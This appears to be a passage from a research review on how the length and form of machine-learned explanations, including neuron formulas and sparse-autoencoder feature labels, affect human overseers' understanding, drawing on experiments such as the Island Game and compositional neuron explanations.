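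People understood the rewards better when distortion was lower. They ranked the squares more accurately (distortion and accuracy correlated at −0.83 and −0.97 on the two grids) and planned better routes (−0.68 and −0.63). Part of the ranking result is automatic, since a map that merges two squares can't show which is worth more. In a second experiment, which used colours instead of grid squares, the ranking results were weaker and lower distortion did not lead to better routes.

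Sanneman and colleagues found that, at least up to eight groups, shortening an explanation makes it less work, but people understand less about the model if the cut removes something true. An overseer may therefore feel more comfortable with a shorter, lower-fidelity explanation despite knowing less about the model.

### Longer rules can look more convincing

People often don't dislike long explanations, even if they are more work. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes two qualities that researchers tend to confuse. A rule is more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if they are more likely to accept it.

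Two rules learned from the same data identify poisonous mushrooms. The first requires only a foul odour. The second requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule matches more than 2,000 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The second takes four more checks to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues find rules like it more convincing.

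Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether a rule's length affects how plausible people find it. Online workers made 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, choosing the more plausible rule in each pair. They tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities (correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 between length and preference). Length made no difference for traffic accidents and films. The earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues review is also mixed. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected some automatically learned rules because they were too short. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, students rated larger models as easier to understand when they knew the subject, and smaller ones when they didn't.

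Some of this preference may come from reading "and" as "or", which would make each extra condition seem to widen a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with entry questions that tested whether people understood that all the conditions had to hold at once. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many people who seem happy with a rule may therefore be unable to apply the "and" that joins its conditions.

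Readers can also favour a longer rule because of a score printed beside it. One rule predicted a bad rating for any film in English, and was right for 52% of 995 films. Adding "released in 2010" raised the figure to 53%, but the longer rule applied to only 55 films. When people saw such numbers, they preferred rules with higher percentages and ignored how many films each percentage was based on. Feature explanations often have scores too, so an overseer could easily choose a longer explanation because it scored slightly higher on a few texts.

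The alien experiments suggest that people judge length differently once they have to use a rule. Participants rated the difficulty of each explanation right after using it to answer a question, and they rated explanations with more lines, more terms and more new concepts as harder. They also earned more per hour if they answered quickly, which could have affected the ratings. Even so, a test of whether overseers can manage a long explanation should ask them to judge cases with it, because the explanation they find more convincing could be the one they are worse at applying.

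## When does an explanation leave people worse off than none?

Testing people only with an explanation can't show that it helps them, because they might have done as well without it. The apartment experiment included participants who saw no formula, and without them it could not have shown that the long formula did harm.

In 1988 the machine-learning researcher Donald Michie built this comparison into a standard for learning systems. A *weak* learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better at the task than people who study only the same data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for the ultra-strong standard because language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions. Researchers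 can measure whether people can use an explanation correctly.

### Hard to find, easy to apply

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) were the first to test a system against Michie's ultra-strong standard, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They based their measure on the comprehension tests that schoolchildren take. People study a rule briefly and are then scored on how accurately they classify new cases without looking at it again.

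Muggleton and colleagues used the definition of a grandparent as their rule, disguised as made-up chemistry so that nobody would recognise it. Participants couldn't work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the definition found by Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The researchers conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained. That is good news for feature explanations, since overseers rarely have to discover the rule themselves.

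In another experiment in the same paper, 78 students who knew some Prolog, a programming language based on logic, answered seven questions about each of four family relations. The rules appeared again next to the first question, so this wasn't purely a test of memory. "Great-grandparent" takes eight lines of code when only "father" and "mother" are available, because each of the three links can be a father or a mother. Some students saw this version, and others saw a three-line version with "parent" as a shortcut. The shortcut made at most a marginal difference to their scores. "Ancestor", defined as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, takes four lines with or without the shortcut.

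Across all students, scores averaged about 6.2 out of 7 for "great-grandparent" and 4.2 for "ancestor". Everyone did "ancestor" last, so they may have been tired. But the "ancestor" rule also takes more work than its length suggests, because a reader has to keep applying it to its own results without knowing how many times. Students who recognised the relation averaged 5.8, compared with 3.1 for those who gave it a wrong name.

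### The Island Game

A correct explanation might also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, beginning with ordinary noughts and crosses. Explanations had no consistent effect in three trials. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well and the schoolchildren in one trial couldn't take in so much information.

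The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the squares of noughts and crosses, and the islands and resources correspond to its winning lines.

The program MIPlain learned rules for winning from positions where the player could win in one, two or three moves. The rules depend on the number of *pairs*, meaning two of a player's marks on a line whose third place is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to create two pairs while the opponent has none. The opponent can block only one of them, so the player completes the other. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and has seven clauses when written out in full.

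Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is, then chose moves in 15 positions. After training, they chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the same 15 positions. During training, both groups saw the correct answers. One group also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why the correct move worked and the wrong one didn't.

The main comparison involved 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 29 in each group. The researchers had left out people whose first scores were unusually high or low.

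| Position winnable in | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| one move | groups about equal | no significant difference |
| two moves | groups about equal | explained group did better (p = 0.028) |
| three moves | groups about equal | explained group got worse (p = 0.005) |

The harm is better supported than the benefit. Because three kinds of position were tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. Only the three-move result meets that threshold. A second sample of 13 university students showed no significant effect, but after dropouts only four were in the self-taught group.

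Some participants also described their strategies in writing. On positions winnable in three moves, online workers rarely mentioned more than one of the four pair counts that the rule requires, and students rarely more than two. People who mentioned more of them chose better moves. Ai and colleagues therefore suspect that people learned only part of the rule and, by following that part, chose worse moves than they would have using their own judgement.

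Halford found something similar in overloaded readers, who may switch to a simpler version of the task without noticing. In the Island Game, using the simpler version apparently left people worse off than having no rule.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues define the *explanatory effect* of a machine-learned rule as a difference in accuracy:

E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = C_ex(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E)

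A machine learns a rule for a concept from a set of examples. The effect of explaining the rule is people's accuracy on new cases after studying the explanation, minus their accuracy after studying only the examples. If they get 70% of answers right with the explanation and 60% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation is harmful.

Their *cognitive window* is a conjecture about when an explanation helps. Under this conjecture, an explanation does harm if it exceeds a length limit, and does no good if it fails to meet a condition on the mental effort involved.

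The length limit assumes that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules. Suppose there are m templates for a clause, such as "A holds if B and C hold", and p names of relations to fill them with. Each clause has one conclusion and at most j conditions. There are m ways to choose a template and p^(1+j) ways to fill it, so for n clauses the number of possible rules is

B(P, H) = m^n p^((1+j)n)

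P is the rule being explained, and n is the largest number of its clauses that everyone in group H can understand. For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possible rules, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion.

From the written answers, Ai and colleagues estimated the clause limit, n, at two for the online workers and four for the students. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which exceeds both limits, so the conjecture predicts harm.

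The large numbers make this look more precise than it is. The calculation uses the same m, p and j for the rule as for the limit, so the comparison depends only on whether seven is more than two or four. The limit also depends on the population, and the researchers estimated it from the same experiment whose result it was supposed to explain. A stronger test would estimate n from one set of rules and then predict which rules in another set will do harm.

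The cost condition concerns the work of applying a rule. To estimate it, Ai and colleagues list every step in answering a question q with rule P, count the symbols in each step, and add them up:

Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t), summed over every step t in S(P, q)

S(P, q) is the list of steps. A variable scores 1 point, as does the final "true" or "false". A constant scores 1 point per character. A relation scores 1 point plus the scores of everything it relates.

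The example task is to find a legal move in noughts and crosses. The board, written row by row, is b(x, x, o, e, x, e, o, e, o), where e is an empty square. This expression counts as 10, one for the name b and nine for the squares.

| Step | Count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ask for a move from this board to an unknown board S | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| find a move from this board to a particular new board | 1 + 10 + 10 | 21 |
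| confirm that this is an answer | 1 | 1 |
| total | | **34** |

In the new board, X has taken the middle square of the bottom row, which happens to win the game.

Ai and colleagues then compare the effort of applying the rule with that of a solution that uses as few basic operations as possible, which in noughts and crosses are making moves and checking whether somebody has won. They predict no benefit if the rule takes at least as much effort. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because it consists of making a move and checking for a win. The rules for two and three moves take less effort, because counting pairs replaces some of the looking ahead. The two-move rule is the only one that meets both conditions, and it was the only one that helped.

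But symbol counts are only a rough guide to human effort. A person sees a board as a picture rather than as ten symbols. Ai and colleagues also ignore the work inside a basic operation, so counting pairs is rated as easy even though a player has to scan every line to do it. The failure to find a benefit for one-move wins is also weak support for the cost condition. These are the easiest positions, so there may have been little left to teach, and groups of 29 could easily miss a small effect.

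### Shorter steps and longer texts

If long rules do harm because people can't learn them whole, teaching the parts first should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with 79 people who arranged fruits by weight using a balance scale. Everyone learned to merge two ordered rows of fruit and to sort a jumbled row, with half learning merging first and half learning sorting first. About half of each group saw explanations of merging generated from machine-learned rules.

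People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The researchers attribute this to people reusing merging as part of the sorting rule, which shortens the rule from five clauses to three. This raises the number of relations from six to eight, but still leaves fewer possible rules to search through. Their measure of difficulty, the number of clauses times the natural logarithm of the number of relations, falls from 5 × ln 6 (9.0) to 3 × ln 8 (6.2).

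The order of practice could also explain some of this. The sorting test came last for everyone, so people who learned sorting second had practised it more recently. The researchers acknowledge they couldn't rule out such effects.

The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because the machine's rule was already the simplest solution and so failed the cost condition. But the explanations may have changed how people sorted. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used a method like quicksort, which divides the items around a chosen one, in training, and 13 did in the test. However, the researchers highlighted the method whose use grew most in each group, which makes chance changes look more meaningful.

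In the Island Game and the sorting study, people adapted the explanations by hand from the machine's rules. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, ideally one that eliminates half of the remaining candidates. They then tried to use the same strategy to find blockages in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

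Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The planned comparison found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three domains (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first trial, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves (p = 0.046) and those who read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations still made no difference. These results are more a reason to run another experiment than a finding, because the researchers chose the subgroup after the planned comparison had failed.

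The expert explanation of how to choose a test is 38 words long. The reader compares the two groups of suspects that each test would produce and chooses the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's explanation is more than 300 words long. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then gives five steps for using them. It includes the same rule, but in brackets. Readers of the alien rules were slower when they had to look up invented names, so the four named tools may have made the explanation harder to use, apart from its length.

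The researchers had asked for clear and concise explanations, and chose this one partly because other language models rated it highly. Those judges were told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, along with accuracy and helpfulness. They also rated the language models' explanations above the hand-made ones from the Island Game and the sorting study. Three judges gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation that was simply wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write and judge better. But a high score from a language model is poor evidence that an explanation will help a person, and selecting feature explanations by such scores could favor longer ones.

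### When the explanation stays on the screen

An overseer can usually look at an explanation again, but the cognitive window describes people who must learn a rule and then use it without seeing it. This difference matters most for the length limit. Readers of the alien rules could see up to ten lines and showed no significant loss of accuracy. An overseer with seven clauses on the screen doesn't need to search through 34 billion possible rules or rely on the two clauses they remember.

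The length limit matters again if overseers work from memory. Someone might read the labels of 200 features in the morning and check transcripts for matches in the afternoon. They would probably remember "lock-related code" and forget the exception for "Sherlock". The Island Game suggests that remembering only part of an explanation can be worse than having none, so a short explanation that people remember in full may be safer.

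An explanation can do harm even when it stays on the screen the whole time. The long apartment formula did, probably because of the arithmetic it required. That harm is closer to the cost condition, which should carry over to overseers better than the length limit does.

Without an explanation, an overseer would usually look at the texts that activate the feature and guess what they have in common. If every highlighted word is "heron", an explanation saves almost no effort. It saves much more when the pattern takes many examples to see, such as when a feature activates on numbers in dates or prices but not years. In the photograph experiment, checking eight concepts took people 50% longer than looking at example photographs and improved their accuracy only slightly, if at all.

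These experiments did not test the harm that inaccurate feature explanations can do. MIPlain's rules were correct, so any harm came from how people handled them. A low-fidelity label, such as the one about negative contractions, could lead people to abandon a correct guess they had made from the examples.

The effect of explaining a feature would be straightforward to measure. One group of overseers could see only example texts for the feature while another saw the same texts with an explanation, and both could then predict the feature's activity on new texts. Repeating this with longer and more accurate explanations would show when the extra detail stops helping, and whether it ever makes predictions worse than those of the group that saw only the examples.

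## When does an explanation become a list that nobody can check?

The usual way to make an explanation fit a feature better is to add another case with "or". Each case may be easy to understand, but someone still has to check whether each one is true. The clearest examples come from image models, for which software has written explanations with up to ten concepts.

### Formulas for single neurons

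Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and alleys. They used pictures with labels for every pixel, from a vocabulary of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activity was highest, then looked for the formula that best matched those pixels. Their score was *intersection over union*, or IoU:

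IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

A formula that matches the neuron's activity exactly scores 1, and one that never overlaps with it scores 0. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search started from single concepts and kept the ten with the best scores. It joined each of these to every other concept with "and", "or" or "and not", kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the formulas were long enough.

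The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and further concepts added little. Both scores are low. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels and a formula is true of 100 pixels, a score of 0.059 means that they share about 11 pixels, and 0.099 means that they share 18, because 18/(100 + 100 − 18) = 0.099. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activity and concepts missing from the vocabulary may account for some of the mismatch. Even so, a reader who learns all ten concepts has a poor description of the average neuron.

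Across 35 of the neurons that Mu and Andreas list individually, the average score rises from 0.055 with one concept to 0.082 with three and 0.095 with ten. The second and third concepts account for about two-thirds of the gain.

Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 40 (31%) were polysemantic. These are some of the formulas, with their descriptions of what the neurons respond to:

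| Neuron | Formula with ten concepts | Description | IoU with 1, 3 and 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court or badminton court, but not football field or railing | sports fields, except football fields | 0.05, 0.12, 0.17 |
| 13 | islet, indoor cavern, canopy, rope bridge, carousel, catacomb, bedchamber, altarpiece, niche or bayou | polysemantic: islands, canopies and others | 0.035, 0.070, 0.089 |
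| 14 | boxing ring, corral, indoor bleachers, fence, military hut, indoor wrestling ring, bakery kitchen, barnyard, outdoor parking garage or horse | fences and horizontal lines | 0.038, 0.061, 0.081 |
| 32 | fire station, bullring, boxing ring, throne room, telephone booth, big top, ring, joss house or bus, but not grandstand | red things | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 |

The choice of concepts in a formula partly reflects the limits of the search, which keeps only ten candidates at each step and so can't return to a combination that scored poorly early on. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best formula. For each unfinished formula, it estimates the highest and lowest scores that any extension could reach, and discards the formula if another is certain to do better. Three concepts from a vocabulary of 1,198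 can form about 15 billion formulas, and this search took about 96 minutes per neuron on ResNet-18.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on formulas of up to three concepts, with a vocabulary in which concepts could overlap (a pixel can be both "table" and "white"). The older search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, with the average for the affected ResNet neurons rising from 0.073 to 0.077. But about three-quarters or more of the corrected formulas in each network contained different concepts, so two formulas with different concepts can fit a neuron almost equally well. This is probably more common with formulas of ten concepts, of which there are about 10³⁵.

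### When a phrase can replace the list

Choosing one concept out of 1,105 takes log₂ 1,105, or about 10 bits. The formula for neuron 106 names ten concepts, so it takes about 100 bits, not counting the "or"s and "not"s. The phrase "sports fields except football fields" names only two. Even if English speakers had a million such concepts to choose from, each would take about 20 bits, and the phrase would take about 40.

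The phrase is short only for a reader who already knows what a sports field is. It also leaves out the formula's railings and adds basketball courts and running tracks. If the neuron responds to those courts and tracks, the phrase is more accurate than the formula as well as shorter. Mu and Andreas didn't score the phrase, so nobody can tell from their results whether it is more accurate.

Summarizing neuron 32 as "red", for example, loses accuracy. The word was in the vocabulary, but on its own it scores 0.045, a third less than the list of fire stations, bullrings and telephone booths. One reason may be that red is too common. If 5% of all pixels were red, a neuron that is active on 0.5% of pixels could score at most 0.1 with "red", even if it were active only on red pixels. A reader given only "red" will expect the neuron to be active far too often, but a reader given only the list may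 not expect it to respond to a red postbox.

Neuron 13's list includes islets and bayous, which both involve water, and altarpieces and niches, which might both be in a church, but no short phrase covers these together with carousels and bedchambers. The list stays at about 100 bits, so it is incompressible in Fass and Feldman's sense.

### Predicting the next member

A reader can continue a list of volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but nobody can continue a list of islets, carousels and altarpieces. This suggests that a disjunction explains a feature if it lets a reader predict a member that isn't on it yet. A disjunction that fails this test may still be harmless if it has only two or three cases, since an overseer can check them separately. One that fails the test and is too long to check case by case is an *unverifiable list*.

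Mu and Andreas print the three-concept formula for each neuron above the ten-concept one, so anyone can try the criterion by reading the first three concepts and guessing what comes later:

| Neuron | First three concepts | Some of the later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | auditorium, indoor cinema, indoor theatre | silver screen, conference centre, lecture room |
| 13 | islet, indoor cavern, canopy | carousel, altarpiece, bayou |
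| 18 | badlands, needleleaf forest, slot machine | arcade machine, junkyard, cow |

Most people could probably guess at least one of the later concepts for neuron 3 but none for neuron 13. Neuron 18 is in between, because "slot machine" suggests "arcade machine" but nothing suggests "cow". A list like this may be several explanations joined together, some of them good. A closed list such as the weekdays has no further members to guess, so the equivalent test is to cover one day and ask the reader to name it.

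Mu and Andreas found that for 28 of the 88 meaningful neurons, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, but the pictures did. For example, cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, but the vocabulary had no concept for vertical rails. A reader who had only the words would probably take these 28 formulas and the 40 polysemantic ones for unrelated lists, which is 68 of the 128, or just over half. People should therefore look at example pictures or texts before rejecting a list as meaningless.

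A prediction also has to be right, and people can find a theme in almost any list. A reader who saw the eight sports grounds in neuron 106's formula would predict football fields, which the formula excludes. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training a language model to write better feature explanations, gives two examples from text. The public description of one feature was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it strongly. For another feature, the public description was third-person singular verbs, but the real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Both public descriptions sounded like general properties and would have seemed to fit the original examples, and only new texts showed that they were wrong.

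An objection to the criterion is that a single line of an unpredictable list can be useful. Mu and Andreas found that a neuron which helped ResNet-18 recognise clean rooms also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified it as a clean room. Nobody would predict igloos from clean rooms, but an overseer looking for ways to fool the network needs only that one line. The trick didn't work on the other networks they tried. An overseer can't rely on the whole of a list that fails the criterion, but it may still contain individual warnings worth following up.

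### The cost of checking

An overseer who receives a list may want to know whether any cases are missing. Suppose that one case is behind 1% of a feature's activations, and someone reads n random texts on which the feature is active. The probability that none of them shows this case is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a case appears in 1% of texts, a check of 100 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 texts. For ten such cases, keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% takes about 530. These figures assume random texts, but people often write descriptions from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and those may not include a case that activates it more weakly.

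The overseer may also want to know whether every case on the list is true. If there are ten cases, each has a 0.95 probability of being right, and they are independent, the probability that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

For a 95% chance that the whole list is right, each case would need a probability of about 99.5%.

A list of unrelated cases takes many examples to check because evidence for one case isn't evidence for the others. If a neuron detects sports fields, finding that it responds to badminton courts makes it more likely that it responds to tennis courts too. But finding that a neuron responds to altarpieces is no evidence that it responds to carousels. Someone would have to test 59 examples of a case without a single failure to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the case is wrong at least 5% of the time. Ten unrelated cases would need 590 examples, while 59 varied examples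 would be enough for one property that covers all ten. An audit of 200 explanations with ten unrelated cases each would need 118,000 examples.

Checking many features also produces false positives. If 16,000 features should all fail a test but each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 800 will pass. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses this with tests that researchers can stop at any point without raising the false positive rate. It also limits the share of false discoveries across all the features. But the method tests whether removing a feature has an effect, so a feature can pass even if its description is wrong.

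Some parts of an explanation can't be checked at all with the data that produced it. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of a formula that the older search found:

(ball pit or flower) and not dining room

A reader would think that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing in it supports or contradicts this. It does contain flowers in dining rooms. The optimal search instead produced

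(flower and not dining room) or ball pit

which has the same score and applies the exclusion only where there is evidence for it. Text has the same problem. In an example from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. Reading more texts from the same dataset won't expose the mistake, so someone has to write new ones, such as "Goodbye Tom".

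### One case to accept, every case to reject

Overseers have to go through the whole list to reject an input, although they can accept one as soon as they find a case that fits.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a family of rules interpretable if, for some fixed number k, k facts about the input are always enough to justify the answer, whether it is yes or no. For rules made of yes-or-no properties, they prove that this holds exactly when both the rule and its negation can be written in disjunctive normal form with at most k literals in each term.

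A list of ten unrelated properties does badly by this standard. One fact is enough for "yes", but "no" takes ten.

To confirm that a pixel fits the explanation of neuron 106, a reader has to check three facts: the pixel belongs to one of the sports grounds, it isn't in a football field, and it isn't part of a railing. The reader can reject the pixel if it belongs to a football field or a railing, but otherwise has to rule out all eight sports grounds. If the vocabulary had a single concept for sports grounds, one check would replace those eight.

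Some rules with several cases need only a few facts either way. Take an invented feature that is active on "must" or "shall" in a contract or a statute. Written out, it has four cases:

("must" and contract) or ("must" and statute) or ("shall" and contract) or ("shall" and statute)

Suppose a rule answers "yes" when the word is "must" or "shall" and the text is a contract or a statute. Two facts justify a "yes", such as that the word is "must" and the text is a contract. Two facts also justify a "no", either that the word is neither "must" nor "shall" or that the text is neither a contract nor a statute. Cooper and colleagues prove that a rule which never needs more than k facts to justify an answer can be written with at most kᵏ cases, which is 4 for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 256 for k = 4. The number of cases alone is a poor guide to how hard a rule is to check, since 27 cases can be manageable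 if they combine the same few conditions.

These bounds count the facts that justify an answer, but finding those facts may take longer. Cooper and colleagues compared their rules with decision trees on accuracy and explanation size, and this comparison doesn't show how well people use the rules. Their definition can also be too strict because it doesn't account for what readers know. Someone who can see that a picture shows a kitchen doesn't have to consider carousels and catacombs separately. And if the cases are exact words, a computer can search the list instantly. A long list can therefore be easy to apply, as the ten-line rules about aliens were. Checking whether the list is correct still takes a lot of work, because searching ten cases quickly doesn't confirm them.

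### Several descriptions for one feature

Language models may need even longer lists than image models. Mu and Andreas also studied a small network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores for explanations of its neurons were still rising with formulas of more than 30 concepts, most of which were individual words. Because a neuron might respond to a group of words with similar meanings, Mu and Andreas added an operator that stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word, so the single term "neighbours of couch" matches any of five related words. A neuron with this term in its formula pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas added "near a couch" to a sentence, the network wrongly answered "contradiction", as they had expected from the formula.

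More recent methods write the cases in ordinary language. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) gives every feature five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate the feature, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe what the texts in each cluster share. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that an earlier project had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

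Kopf and colleagues test a description by generating texts to match it, then comparing the feature's activity on those texts and on control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a matching text produces more activity than a control text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
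| GPT-2 XL neurons, with descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small sparse-autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma sparse-autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Picking the best of five descriptions raises any score, including the high ones for GPT-2 XL. Even descriptions that belong to other neurons reach 0.65 this way. A high best score means that at least one description is right, but an overseer who reads the five as alternatives joined by "or" needs every one to be right, so the average is more relevant. For GPT-2 XL the average is 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 of an older method that writes one description. For the sparse-autoencoder features, the kind that audits mostly use, it is close to chance or below it. So a list of five could include four descriptions that predict almost nothing but that an overseer still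 has to check.

Kopf and colleagues also measure how similar the five descriptions are, which resembles an automated version of the criterion about predicting a further member. For one neuron, almost every description mentioned units of time, so a reader could merge them into one. For another, the descriptions ranged from special occasions to US presidents. One of the paper's researchers labelled the clusters for six features and rated how mixed they were. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure, but six features and one rater are very little evidence. The measure also compares only the descriptions' wording, so it could miss a common element that the wording leaves out, like the vertical rails on cradles and buses.

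In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to make explanations easier to prove wrong. They find sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, which is a harder test than unrelated sentences. If a feature supposedly responds to lock-related code, such a sentence might mention a lock in a story. They also write explanations in a structured format made of components and refine them over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. They report that both the format and the procedure improved the explanations, and that the harder test exposed biases in existing methods. Separate components should also help an overseer, because a counterexample can rule out one component without discrediting the rest.

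Descriptions are often too broad. The researchers behind the text detector compared their descriptions with exact text patterns and found that about half were nearly perfect. The others covered the texts on which the feature was active but also many on which it wasn't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* similarly concludes that, in the settings it covers, features that seem to represent reasoning may track simpler things that tend to occur alongside it. A short label such as "reasoning" can easily pass the test of suggesting further members even when those members are wrong.

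### Labels that fit too many features

Replacing a list with a short phrase can make it impossible to tell which feature the phrase describes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, which averaged three words, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

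McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. Knowing the label provides 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). Some labels leave many more candidates. An overseer who reads that a model used its "plural nouns" feature can't tell which of the 101 features with that label it was.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for features in general. The 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and features in different layers can respond to much the same thing. McCann also notes that many of the features come from the same conceptual area, which makes repeated labels likely. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often but didn't test this. Those labels are sometimes longer, which could make them more distinctive.

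The overlap matters most when the features behave differently. The annotators noted that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. The label can fit all of these features, and an ordinary test of whether it predicts one feature's activity won't reveal that it fits the others equally well. McCann proposes a test that would. It takes two features with similar activity, finds texts on which only one of them is active, and checks whether the explanation identifies the right texts. An explanation that is equally true of both features will be right about half the time. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise consider the evidence for a description stronger if the description distinguishes a feature from similar ones.

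Mu and Andreas's formulas suggest how much detail is needed to tell features apart. With one concept per neuron, only 42% of the explanations they found belonged to a single neuron, and "pool table" alone described 15 neurons. With three concepts, 97% were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Part of this increase is automatic, since two long formulas can differ in an unimportant detail. But if three concepts already distinguish almost all the neurons, the need to tell features apart is a weak reason to list ten. The extra detail can also be a condition on a single case instead of another "or". "Plural nouns in algebra" separates one feature from many of the others this way, and a reader can still predict new examples from it.

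## Can a complex feature be given a shorter explanation?

Some features need long explanations, however well worded, because they respond to several things. Researchers can still train a different autoencoder with simpler features, write explanations in a language with more operations or more words, or teach overseers ideas that make the explanation short. All of these options have drawbacks, often for the overseer.

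### Splitting features into simpler ones

If a feature responds to islands, canopies and carousels, a larger dictionary might have a separate feature for each, with a one-word label. But the overseer then has three labels to read instead of one. The public autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 2B include dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. At ten seconds a label, reading the smaller dictionary would take 44 hours and the larger one 181.

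Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure this trade-off in bits. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a record of a model's activity. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which features are active and how strongly. Over a large dataset the decoder's share of the cost becomes negligible, and the description length per token is at most about

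L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually lowers L₀ but makes each active feature more expensive to specify. For the model GPT-2, with B set to 7, the formula gives:

| What the sender transmits | Active per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| the raw activity | 768 numbers | 5,376 |
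| features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 features | 1,405 |
| one entry from a dictionary of all possible 128-token texts | 1 entry | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for the last row, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure, although it loses some of the activity.

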